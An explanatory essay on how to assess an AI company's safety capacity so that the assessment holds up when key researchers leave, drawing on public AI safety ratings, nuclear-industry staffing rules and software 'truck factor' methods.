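# How to measure an AI company's safety capacity so that the result holds when key people leave

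## What safety capacity is, and why departures make it hard to judge

When the head of safety at an AI company resigns, outsiders have to decide whether anything has changed. A regulator may wonder whether the company's safety promises still hold, an investor whether the shares now carry more risk, and a job applicant whether the team she is about to join will exist in a year. They usually have little to go on beyond a resignation post, a company statement and the name of a successor. In July 2026, for example, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the departing head's role. From that report alone, an outsider can't tell whether the company lost its main check on risky releases or only redrew its organization chart.

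The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems do most of their safety work in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of these companies, argues that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outsiders therefore rely on the presence of respected researchers in place of evidence they can't check. But researchers leave, sometimes several at once. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that people who built safeguards at leading AI companies publicly quit within a single week in February 2026.

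### What the work consists of

Safety capacity is an organization's ability to find the dangers in its AI systems, reduce them, and hold back a system when it should. Much of the visible work consists of tests, policies and reports.

The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks from the relevant field. They may switch off its safety filters first, to see what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them. They then compare the result with a level of danger that the company set in advance.

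Those levels belong in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for, when it acts on them, and who decides. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its member companies set thresholds for extreme risks, assess models against them, and apply mitigations. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

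A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that companies differ widely in how they describe the role of outside testers, and often leave out details of method. The framework and the card both stay on the company's website after everyone who wrote them has left, so an assessor can still learn from the framework what the company promised to do for every model, and from the card what it reports having done for one.

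### Skill, authority, resources and will

Safety capacity has four components. Skill means that people at the company know how to do the work, such as designing a test, interpreting an odd result or building a safeguard that holds. Authority means that somebody responsible for safety has a decision right, the recognized power to make, block or overrule a particular decision, such as the release of a model. Resources are staff, computing power, access to the model and time. Will means that the people with authority are ready to use it even when doing so has a downside for the company.

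METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a similar division. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based the draft mainly on the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law. The draft's section on risk responsibility lists defining responsibilities, allocating appropriate resources and promoting a healthy risk culture, which are close to authority, resources and will. The section doesn't list skill separately, though every test in the document depends on it.

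A company can have any three of the four and still fail.

Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety issues in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. The developers presumably had the power, money and inclination to fix these issues, but lacked the skill to find them, or at least to find them in time.

A company's safety staff can be capable and well funded but lack authority. Suppose they discover that a new model gives usable help with cyberattacks. Their leader is willing to stop the launch but can only recommend a delay. If the head of product decides on launches, the model may still go out on schedule.

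A team can also have the skill and authority to test models but lack the resources. Imagine two testers who know how to run every evaluation in the framework, hold a real veto and have used it. The full set of tests takes them three months, but the company finishes a new model every month. Either most models go out partly tested or the testers veto nearly everything, which a company is unlikely to tolerate for long. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation warns its inspectors about the same problem in *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), its guide to judging whether a nuclear site has the right people. The guide says it isn't enough for a site operator to show that somebody "covers" each role; the people in post must be able to do the work to the required standard in the time they have.

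The best example of an absence of will is an allegation by David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches. He quit in the autumn of 2026 and blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one man's account, but the incentive behind it is real enough. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarizes the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's point that, because pausing development is so expensive, companies have strong reasons to comply with their own commitments only superficially.

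Will is also the component that routine work gives the least evidence about. It becomes visible only when safety and revenue conflict, so a company whose models have all passed their tests comfortably has shown almost nothing about it. Strength in one component cannot make up for weakness in another. If nobody has to act on a team's findings, adding ten excellent testers does not help, and an average across the four components would hide that problem.

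### What remains when people leave

Institutional capacity is the part of safety capacity that remains when particular people leave, because it rests on procedures, records, offices and trained successors. Suppose two companies test their models equally well today, but one relies on a researcher who hasn't written down her method, and the other on a written protocol that four people have already used. Their safety capacity is about the same, but the second company has much more institutional capacity.

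Nuclear regulators have used a version of this idea for years. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires an operator to keep a Nuclear Baseline, a demonstration that its structure, staffing and competence are and will remain sufficient for safety. ONR defines organisational capability as a combination of structures, specialisms, individual and collective competence, and the resource capacity to carry out defined activities. The baseline includes a core safety capability, which is the knowledge, experience and resources that the operator should keep in-house so that it has "enduring control and oversight of nuclear safety at all times." A role is included in the baseline because of its responsibilities, not the personal qualities of whoever holds it, although ONR does expect evidence that the holder is competent.

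The nuclear precedent should be applied to AI companies with care. A reactor's basic safety tasks change slowly, but an AI company may need a new kind of test for its next model, so its written procedures go out of date sooner. People who can design new tests are also harder to replace than people who can run existing ones. ONR's definition of capability doesn't include the will to use it, which its guide addresses mainly through principles on leadership and decision-making.

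Will is probably the hardest of the four to make institutional. A company can write authority into a charter and resources into a budget, and it can pass on much of its skill through training and records, but it can't write down a readiness to lose money. The nearest substitutes are arrangements that make caution less risky for the person who exercises it. Brundage and colleagues, drawing lessons from aviation, name two: structural independence for the people who report safety problems, and protection from retaliation.

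A key person is someone whose departure would leave a safety task undone, done worse, or without authority. A safety task is a recurring piece of safety work with a result that somebody can check, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. "Done worse" should mean that the task no longer meets the standard the company set for it. Otherwise nearly everyone would count as a key person, since almost any departure slows something down for a few weeks.

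On this definition, a person is key to a particular task. A researcher stops being key to an evaluation once a colleague can run it unaided, even though her talent and fame haven't changed. Seniority is also a poor guide to who is key. ONR tells inspectors not to look only at managers, because control-room staff, maintainers and people who write safety documents can all affect nuclear safety. It wants operators to look for "singleton" roles, which depend on one person, and to have succession plans for them. At an AI company, the person in such a role could easily be an engineer unknown outside the company who maintains the software that every evaluation runs on.

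### Doing the work, protecting it, and vouching for it

People become important to a company's safety in different ways, and the damage when they leave differs accordingly.

Some key people do the safety work themselves. They run evaluations, build safeguards or, like Robinson, write reports. When one of them leaves, a task stops, falls behind or is done less well. An outsider may notice that a system card is less detailed or late. The company can repair the loss by hiring and training as long as enough of the method is written down or known to colleagues.

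Others protect the work from commercial pressure. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. A protector refuses, and the company accepts her refusal. After she leaves, the same testers may keep running the same tests and the company may keep publishing cards of the same length, but a bad result may no longer delay a launch. This loss is the most dangerous to overlook, because the documents look much the same before and after.

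The choice of successor matters a good deal. ONR holds that nobody should both perform an operational role and oversee the same activity. An inspector applying that rule to an AI company would check whether an executive in charge of both research and safety had to approve the release of models their own researchers had built. The executive might not have to, if someone else makes the final decision.

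A third kind of person has a reputation that leads outsiders to trust the company. If that is all she contributed, her departure doesn't change the company's ability to find and reduce dangers, but outsiders lose a piece of evidence about it. An assessor who relied on her presence should become less certain about the company without marking it down.

Real people mix these roles, which can be hard to separate. Fame can give a scientist authority, because a chief executive may hesitate to overrule someone whose resignation would make the front pages. Her fame then protects the work, and the company loses some real capacity when she leaves, even if she had not run a test in years. An assessor therefore needs to find out how a famous person's reputation affected decisions inside the company before dismissing it as publicity.

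### Two errors, and who pays for them

Anyone who scores a company's safety capacity can go wrong in two opposite directions when somebody leaves.

One error is to leave a company's score unchanged after its safety capacity has gone. An assessor who scores documents can easily make this error, because the framework is still published, the office of head of safety still exists, and the latest system card covers tests that the departed staff ran before they left. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a company and treating it as the whole. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it once an assumption fails. Those assumptions should include that the person who could block a release still works at the company.

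The other error is a score that falls when a company has lost only a famous name. Public attention is a bad measure of what a company has lost. Fortune (2026) compared the reach of three resignation posts. Jacob Coxon's, on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million, and that of Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on Anthropic's safeguards team, drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a company builds the basic model, not on a safety team. His departure may have weakened safety at Anthropic, but the view count is no evidence of that. Fortune thought the difference in reach had more to do with a public readier to hear the warning.

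The second error is tempting because resignations do carry information. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that keeps a public log of AI incidents, recorded Coxon's departure as an "AI Hazard," meaning a plausible source of future harm. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) labels the reasoning behind that entry as AI-generated. Critics quoted in another Fortune (2026) article complained that Coxon had given no specific instances of negligence that anyone could check or correct. An assessor can use a resignation letter that describes a specific event, such as a skipped test or an overruled veto, but she can learn very little about how the company works from a general warning about what the writer fears.

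Even a detailed letter mostly describes the past. If Robinson is right about OpenAI's culture, it was the same the week before he resigned, and a score that drops the day he leaves was already too high. The assessor then has to make two separate corrections, one for what his account shows about the company while he was there and another for the work that nobody now does as well as he did.

How much harm each error does depends on the decision. The first error is the most serious for a regulator. Under the EU's AI law, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026 and include requests for information, access to models and recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A regulator who believes that a company's checks still work has little reason to use these powers.

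Investors and insurers can lose money both by missing a risk and by rating a sound company too low. According to another Fortune (2026) report, AI companies that go public in the United States must disclose their risks in a prospectus called an S-1. A safety team's dependence on two people could reasonably count as such a risk. Miles Brundage, who now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, told Fortune (2026) that his group has "a lot of conversations with insurers." Government agencies and businesses must make a similar judgement when they choose an AI system to buy.

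Employees and applicants have to decide whether to work at the company. After he left, Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to think about that. It helps them to know which tasks have lost their owner, because a newcomer might be able to take one over, and whether anyone would listen to her if she did.

The second error also harms everyone who relies on these scores. If scores drop whenever a famous researcher leaves, a company that wants a good score will spend its money on keeping famous researchers. It will have no reason to train the four unknown people who could do the same work, because training them wouldn't raise its score.

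## What existing ratings of AI companies measure

The main public ratings of AI companies are based on policies, test reports, legal structures and public statements. None awards marks for famous researchers as such. Most of this material stays the same when somebody resigns, so a company won't drop in the ratings merely because a famous researcher left. For the same reason, it may keep its grade after losing the people who earned it.

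### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the ratings. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Each indicator is a collection of facts about one topic, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

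The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent every company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed, using written descriptions of each grade. In governance, for example, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels," and an F means the company has no credible accountability framework. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats whistleblowers. Readers can't tell how each reviewer weighed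 these factors, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score, and the six domain scores into an overall grade.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
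| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a complete failure in one has little effect on the overall grade. If Anthropic's B for governance became an F, its overall score would fall by about half a point, to roughly 2.1, and its grade would drop from a C+ to a C. Someone who saw only the overall grade could not tell that the company's accountability had collapsed.

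Small changes in the overall grade also mean less than they seem to. OpenAI's drop from a C+ in the winter edition to a C is very weak evidence that anything at the company changed, because its score is only 0.02 below the boundary. The institute's own text still calls it a C+ in one place. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer grading OpenAI one letter higher in one domain would have been about enough to keep it at C+. Some reviewers skipped some domains, so each remaining reviewer had even more influence in those domains.

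The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several limits of its method. Companies control what they disclose, so reviewers have trouble telling whether a company does little safety work or just publishes little about it. The institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says that its focus on practices it can observe and document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture." Culture includes much of what the previous section called will, so the Index is weakest on the component that a company will probably find hardest to preserve when people leave.

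### Scoring only the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is much narrower, scoring only the safety frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Their 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

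Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the company has stated the largest risk it is willing to accept in each area. A framework gets 0% if this is missing, 50% if it is covered moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can look up the passage and change it. The AI Safety Index does not provide anything comparable for its grades.

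Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would score 54%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are based on practices that nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a framework may not reflect what a company does. Their scores would be too low for a company with strong internal practices but brief documents, and too high for one that ignores its own detailed promises. Their example is xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a system card. They also score whether a process exists rather than whether it works, so a company can earn good marks for having danger thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything.

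An earlier version of SaferAI's rating counted research papers and system cards. The team dropped them partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether anyone at Anthropic still does it, because the paper would stay the same even if everyone who did the work had left.

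Frameworks have a milder version of this problem. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The problem is milder because a framework states what the company intends to keep doing, and outsiders can easily notice when it is replaced, but they can't easily notice a change in who carries it out.

### Three other ratings

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on a wider range of safety practices until its last update in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Their study put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%. They say the results differ because other ratings count research output and system cards, while theirs rewards explicit commitments, and Meta's framework contained more of those.

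Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures what companies disclose, including about training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score fell to about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. That edition also introduced new indicators and added companies, so some of the fall may come from those changes. Resignations would affect this rating only if the remaining staff published less, which is reasonable for a measure of disclosure but a problem if someone reads the score as a measure of safety capacity.

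Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises, most of which date from 2023. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, more than a year after Jan Leike resigned. A company can score well after losing key staff because the researchers didn't assess who remained to keep the promises.

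Agreement between these ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them share material, and a mistake in that material could easily affect more than one rating. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, although its own reviewers do the grading. It also bases its count of safety research on a list that Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch.

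### What would happen if ten people left

Suppose a company's ten best-known safety researchers resign on the same day, while its policies, legal structure and released models stay the same. For any indicator, an assessor can ask whether the score would change in the rating's next edition, and whether it should.

The table below applies this test to twelve indicators from the AI Safety Index. For each one, it shows whether the score would change, based on the kind of evidence the institute collects, and whether it should change. The second answer is a judgement that assumes the ten people did or led a good part of the safety work.

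| Indicator | Main evidence | Would the score move? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Reported tests of the current flagship model | Not before the next model | Yes, if they ran the tests |
| Pre-deployment external safety testing | Access the company gave to outside testers | No | A little, since staff must act on the findings |
| Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark | Behavior of a finished model | No | No |
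| Risk governance | Roles and oversight described in the framework | No | Yes, if they held those roles |
| Internal monitoring and control | Published plans for watching AI used inside the company | No | Yes, if they built or ran the monitors |
| Existential safety strategy | Published plans, essays and research agendas | No | Yes, if nobody left can carry out the plans |
| Technical AI safety research | Papers published since 2023 | No | Yes |
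| Supporting external safety research | Grants, mentoring and access to models | A little, if mentors leave | A little |
| Company structure and mandate | Legal form and ownership | No | No |
| Whistleblowing policy quality | Text of the policy and survey answers | No | No |
| Reporting culture and track record | Known disputes, retaliation and departures over safety | Yes, if they leave in public protest | Only for what the protest reveals |
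| Extreme-risk transparency | Public statements by the company and its leaders | Perhaps, if they spoke for the company | Hardly |

If key people left, five of the twelve scores should change substantially, but none of those five would. Three other scores might change, but for those a departure is the weakest evidence of whether the company can still do the work.

#### Published research

The research indicator has the most obvious defect. The Future of Life Institute counts the papers relevant to extreme risks that each company published from 2023 through May 2026. Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4. The other four companies published none.

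A running total like this can't fall. Half of OpenAI's 28 papers date from 2023 and 2024, and they still count even if every author has since left. When a researcher moves to a competitor, her new papers count for the competitor, but her former employer keeps the credit for her old ones. If OpenAI had stopped all safety research on 1 June 2026, it would still have three times as many papers as Meta in the next edition.

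The institute gives figures for each year, so an assessor could partly correct the problem by ignoring papers older than twelve months and checking how many of the rest have a lead author who still works at the company. Both steps need only public information. The corrected figure would still leave out people who test models and never publish, and companies that employ prolific authors would score higher, but the figure would at least fall when those authors left.

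A similar problem affects the indicator for existential safety strategy. Anthropic's entry lists an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an approach to alignment by one of its researchers, Sam Bowman. If Bowman left, the approach would still be online. The institute does record whether a document is a strategy the leadership has declared or a researcher's proposal, which is useful because a company has much less reason to continue with a proposal after its author leaves.

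#### What leaders say in public

The indicator for extreme-risk transparency depends more openly on individuals. It considers whether a company and its leaders acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how often and how specifically they talk about it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent skeptic of such risks, left in November 2025, so the Future of Life Institute removed his statement from Meta's entry. The same entry quoted a warning about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure that Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, wrote before he joined the company.

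Meta's record on this indicator changed because one man left and another arrived. Neither event shows that Meta became better at finding or reducing dangers. New leaders can change a company's priorities, and the same edition credits Meta with a fuller safety framework. But the framework is better evidence of that change, and the Index already scores it elsewhere.

#### Whistleblowing policies and company structure

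The Future of Life Institute scores AI companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, including anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other rated company averages above 1.0. These scores shouldn't fall if ten researchers resign, because a good policy protects whoever works at the company.

The ratings don't show whether a company's reporting policy works. Five of the items cover checks on the reporting system, such as statistics on how long investigations take and regular outside audits. Meta got full marks for training its staff, but every other score on these five items was zero. An employee who wants to report a skipped test can therefore read what the company has promised her, but she can't read what happened to the last person who tried. If the ten people who left were also the ones colleagues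 took their worries to, the remaining staff would have to rely on a written policy that may never have been used without them.

Company structure should also keep its place in the ratings. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. These arrangements outlast any researcher, so they are part of institutional capacity if they work. The indicator for company structure covers only the powers that exist on paper. It doesn't show whether the people who hold those powers would receive a warning in time or act on it.

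#### Departures as evidence

One indicator, reporting culture and whistleblowing track record, does take account of people leaving. The Future of Life Institute lists "departures linked to safety governance" among the evidence for it and advises reviewers to give events from the past 24 months double weight. A public mass resignation should lower this score, but ten people leaving quietly for better-paid jobs probably would not, although the company might lose just as much ability.

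This makes sense for judging the culture before they resigned, but it doesn't measure what the company can still do afterwards. The indicator also depends on which departures the institute's staff happen to include. Its entry for Anthropic reports no known whistleblower or retaliation incidents and doesn't mention Mrinank Sharma's public resignation in February 2026, almost four months before the cut-off. People can reasonably disagree about whether his departure was linked to safety governance, but the institute doesn't explain why it left him out.

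### What companies said about their safety teams

One question in the survey could have filled part of this gap. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to name each team that works mainly on technical safety research and describe its mission. It also asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff, with each person counted once, and told companies to separate immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a chatbot's restrictions, from longer-term research.

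Only Z.ai gave a headcount, reporting "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety. Anthropic named four teams and linked to their work. Meta named its teams and linked to a safety report. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment.

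Days after the Future of Life Institute published the Index, Chen reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Heidecke, was leaving. That made an answer consisting largely of names and topics out of date almost at once. The names had also appeared in the material that reviewers used to grade OpenAI's safety framework. The institute notes on its website that the Index doesn't cover events after 3 June, so OpenAI's grades still rest on evidence from when Heidecke held the post.

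Reviewers seem to care whether a safety team exists. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly better grades for safety frameworks because they have dedicated safety teams, even though neither has published a framework. But the reviewers had a staff count from only one of the nine companies, and it covered only product safety. They could not tell whether any of the three leading companies had a safety team of five people or a hundred.

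A headcount is a crude measure, because a team of forty may still have only one person who knows how to interpret its biology tests. But the headcount would fall when people left, and a company could report it without naming anyone or revealing a secret. The survey also calls for some care. For instance, the answer its table lists for OpenAI on the final round of safety tests describes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model.

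### Whether famous names color the grades

Fame is not one of the formal scoring criteria, but AI safety is a small field, and the reviewers know many of the prominent researchers at these companies by reputation and presumably some in person. A reviewer who admires a company's scientists may read a vague commitment from that company more generously than the same words from a competitor.

Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality spreads to judgements about others. Edward Thorndike described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were far too similar to be separate judgements.

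Rankings of companies have the same weakness. Fortune magazine compiles its list of most admired companies by asking executives and analysts to rate firms on qualities such as innovation and responsibility to the community. Gerald Fryxell and Jia Wang found in *The Fortune Corporate "Reputation" Index* (1994) that the raters' views of a firm's financial prospects influenced nearly all of these ratings. Brad Brown and Susan Perry proposed a correction in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo From Fortune's "Most Admired" Companies* (1994). They used past financial results to predict each firm's rating and treated only the unexplained remainder as information about its other qualities.

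That correction wouldn't work on the AI Safety Index, because nine companies are too few for the statistics, there is no agreed measure of how famous a safety team is, and the individual grades are secret. The indirect evidence is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains, which is what we would expect if graders were relying on a general impression. But these companies are also among the richest and most experienced developers, so they might well do better at everything.

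SaferAI's study is a helpful comparison because Stelling and colleagues tied each mark to a quotation, which leaves less room for reputation to affect the scores. Anthropic and OpenAI also came first and second there, so their lead in the Index can be explained without reputation. Google DeepMind's case is less certain. It came fifth of twelve in SaferAI's study, behind Meta, but the Index puts it well ahead of Meta. Its much larger research output may account for that lead, perhaps with some help from its reputation.

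The reviewers' comments suggest that any halo effect is limited. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, a B-. That may be fair, since reviewers also judged its framework the most detailed of the five that companies in the Index have published.

The institute could test for the effect by removing staff names from the evidence it gives to half of the reviewers, leaving the company names in place, and comparing the two sets of grades. With seven reviewers, a single edition would prove little, but several editions together might show whether the effect exists. If the grades depended on the names, assessors would have reason to expect grades to be too high while famous people are at the company and to fall too far when they leave.

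### The raters' defense

Raters can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that outsiders can score only what companies disclose, and no company publishes a list of who can run which test. Guessing at such things would make an index less reliable than one based on documents. Stelling and colleagues add that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. They consider a low score informative even if the company does more in private, because a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account.

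Stable indicators also allow companies to be compared over time. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its winter edition and added two. By comparing successive documents, it could show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development. This is an important finding about the companies' will, and a list of staff would not have revealed it. If the institute began to deduct points for resignations, its grades would be somewhat less comparable between editions and would start to change with news coverage.

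The defense is strongest for indicators of something lasting, such as a legal structure or a written promise, and weaker for indicators used as proxies for ability. A count of old papers, for example, is perfectly stable, but partly because it doesn't fall when the company loses the people who wrote them.

In its analysis of whistleblowing policies, the Future of Life Institute gives 0 points for any item on which it has no information. It could score its question about safety teams the same way and publish the result next to the grade, without changing the 37 indicators. Based on the Summer 2026 answers, eight of the nine companies, including the top three in the Index, would have scored 0 on disclosing the size of their safety staff.

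## Finding which safety tasks depend on which people

The public ratings don't show who at a company can do which safety work. An assessor who wants to know how a departure would affect that work has to make a table herself or persuade the company to make one. The table has a row for each safety task, with the names of everyone who can do it unaided. The number of names in a row is the task's coverage.

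### Building the coverage table

The assessor should start by listing tasks, because a list that starts with people tends to include only the well-known ones. Many of the tasks can be found in the company's safety framework, since somebody has to carry out each promise to test, monitor or report. Others can be found in system cards, which describe work that the company does but never promised. Staff can name the rest, such as maintaining the software used to run evaluations.

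The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide for the UK nuclear industry, sets out which roles such a list should include. It counts a role as safety-related if what its holder does or fails to do could affect safety, immediately or later. That includes people who supervise or challenge the work as well as those who do it. The guide also warns against listing everyone with a remote link to safety, such as the caterers who feed the operators, because the important roles would get less attention.

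A task should be narrow enough that a person either can or can't do it. "Capability evaluations" may need two rows if three people can run the existing tests but only one can design a new test when the old ones become too easy for a model.

For each task, the assessor then asks who could do all of it next week if everyone else were away. She should ask the manager and the people the manager names separately, and look more closely wherever their answers differ. Each person should appear under one name only, because double counting can hide how much depends on one person. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million software projects, in which some developers appear under several identities. When the researchers merged these identities, the measured share of projects that depended on a single developer for at least half of all changes rose from 90% to 96%.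 A safety team could have the same problem if its "evaluations lead" and its "release reviewer" are the same person.

The last step is to count the names in each row and mark every task whose coverage is one or zero. The table below does this for an invented company with eight safety staff, A to H. The "agents" in the third row are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

| Safety task | Who can do it unaided | Coverage | Coverage if A leaves |
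|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | A, B, C | 3 | 2 |
| Misuse safeguards | B, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | A, F | 2 | 1 |
| Release recommendation | A | **1** | **0** |
| Incident response | D, E, G | 3 | 3 |
| Framework upkeep | A, H | 2 | 1 |

The release recommendation is the only task that depends on one person today, and that person is A. If she leaves, nobody can make it, and two more tasks will depend on one person each. A is therefore a key person for release recommendations, but not for the other three tasks she can do, as long as her colleagues meet the company's standard without her.

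An outsider can't fill in this table herself, but she can ask the company to fill it in using letters in place of names, as here. Companies have a fair reason to keep the names private, since a competitor could use them to choose whom to recruit.

### What counts as proof that someone can do a task

A company that wants a good result has an incentive to list too many names in each row, so the assessor needs a standard of proof. A job title, a training certificate or an author credit on a system card isn't enough. A credited author may have written two paragraphs of the card and never run a test.

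The Safety Directors Forum describes five principles that some nuclear operators apply when they assess competence. The assessment has to be valid, authentic, sufficient, current and reliable. Suppose B says she can run the capability evaluations:

- For valid evidence, she has to have run an evaluation, since a quiz about evaluations tests something else.
- It is authentic if she did the work herself, without A choosing the settings or explaining the results.
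- It is sufficient if it covers the whole task, from preparing the model to writing up a conclusion.
- It is current if she did the work recently, which the guide usually takes to mean within three to six months.
- It is reliable if the assessor would hold C to the same standard and reach the same verdict a month later.

The best evidence is therefore a dated record of a recent evaluation that B ran from start to finish, with a result that somebody else checked. "Unaided" means without help from another person, but B may use written instructions and the company's software, because she will still have both after A leaves.

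AI tools make authenticity harder to judge. If an AI system wrote the test code and drafted the conclusions, B may have produced a complete evaluation that she doesn't understand. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, proposes looking instead for evidence of understanding, such as whether the person can predict how a system will behave on an input she hasn't seen, find where a given change has to be made, tell essential behavior from incidental behavior, and reconstruct the reason for an odd design decision.

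These questions suit safety work well. An assessor could ask F which harmful actions by an AI agent the company's monitor would probably miss, and why the team set the alarm threshold where it did. If F can only say that A chose the threshold, monitoring has a coverage of one.

### The truck factor

Software engineers have worried for decades about projects that depend on a few people. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked on a mailing list what would happen to the programming language Python if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared. He had just come from a meeting where dependence on van Rossum was the main objection to using the language. Engineers now use the term "truck factor" for the smallest number of people whose loss, for example from being hit by a truck, would stop a project from functioning.

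Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's version history, the log of who changed which file and when. Their method has five steps:

1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation and code copied from other projects.
2. Merge accounts that seem to belong to the same person.
3. Trace who created each file and who changed it afterwards.
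4. Score every developer's authorship of every file, and decide who counts as an author.
5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, then check how many files still have an author. Repeat until fewer than half do. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

The authorship score in step 4 is:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

DOA stands for degree of authorship. FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes she made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. Creating the file raises her score about as much as making seven changes. Other people's changes lower her score, but each one lowers it by less than the one before.

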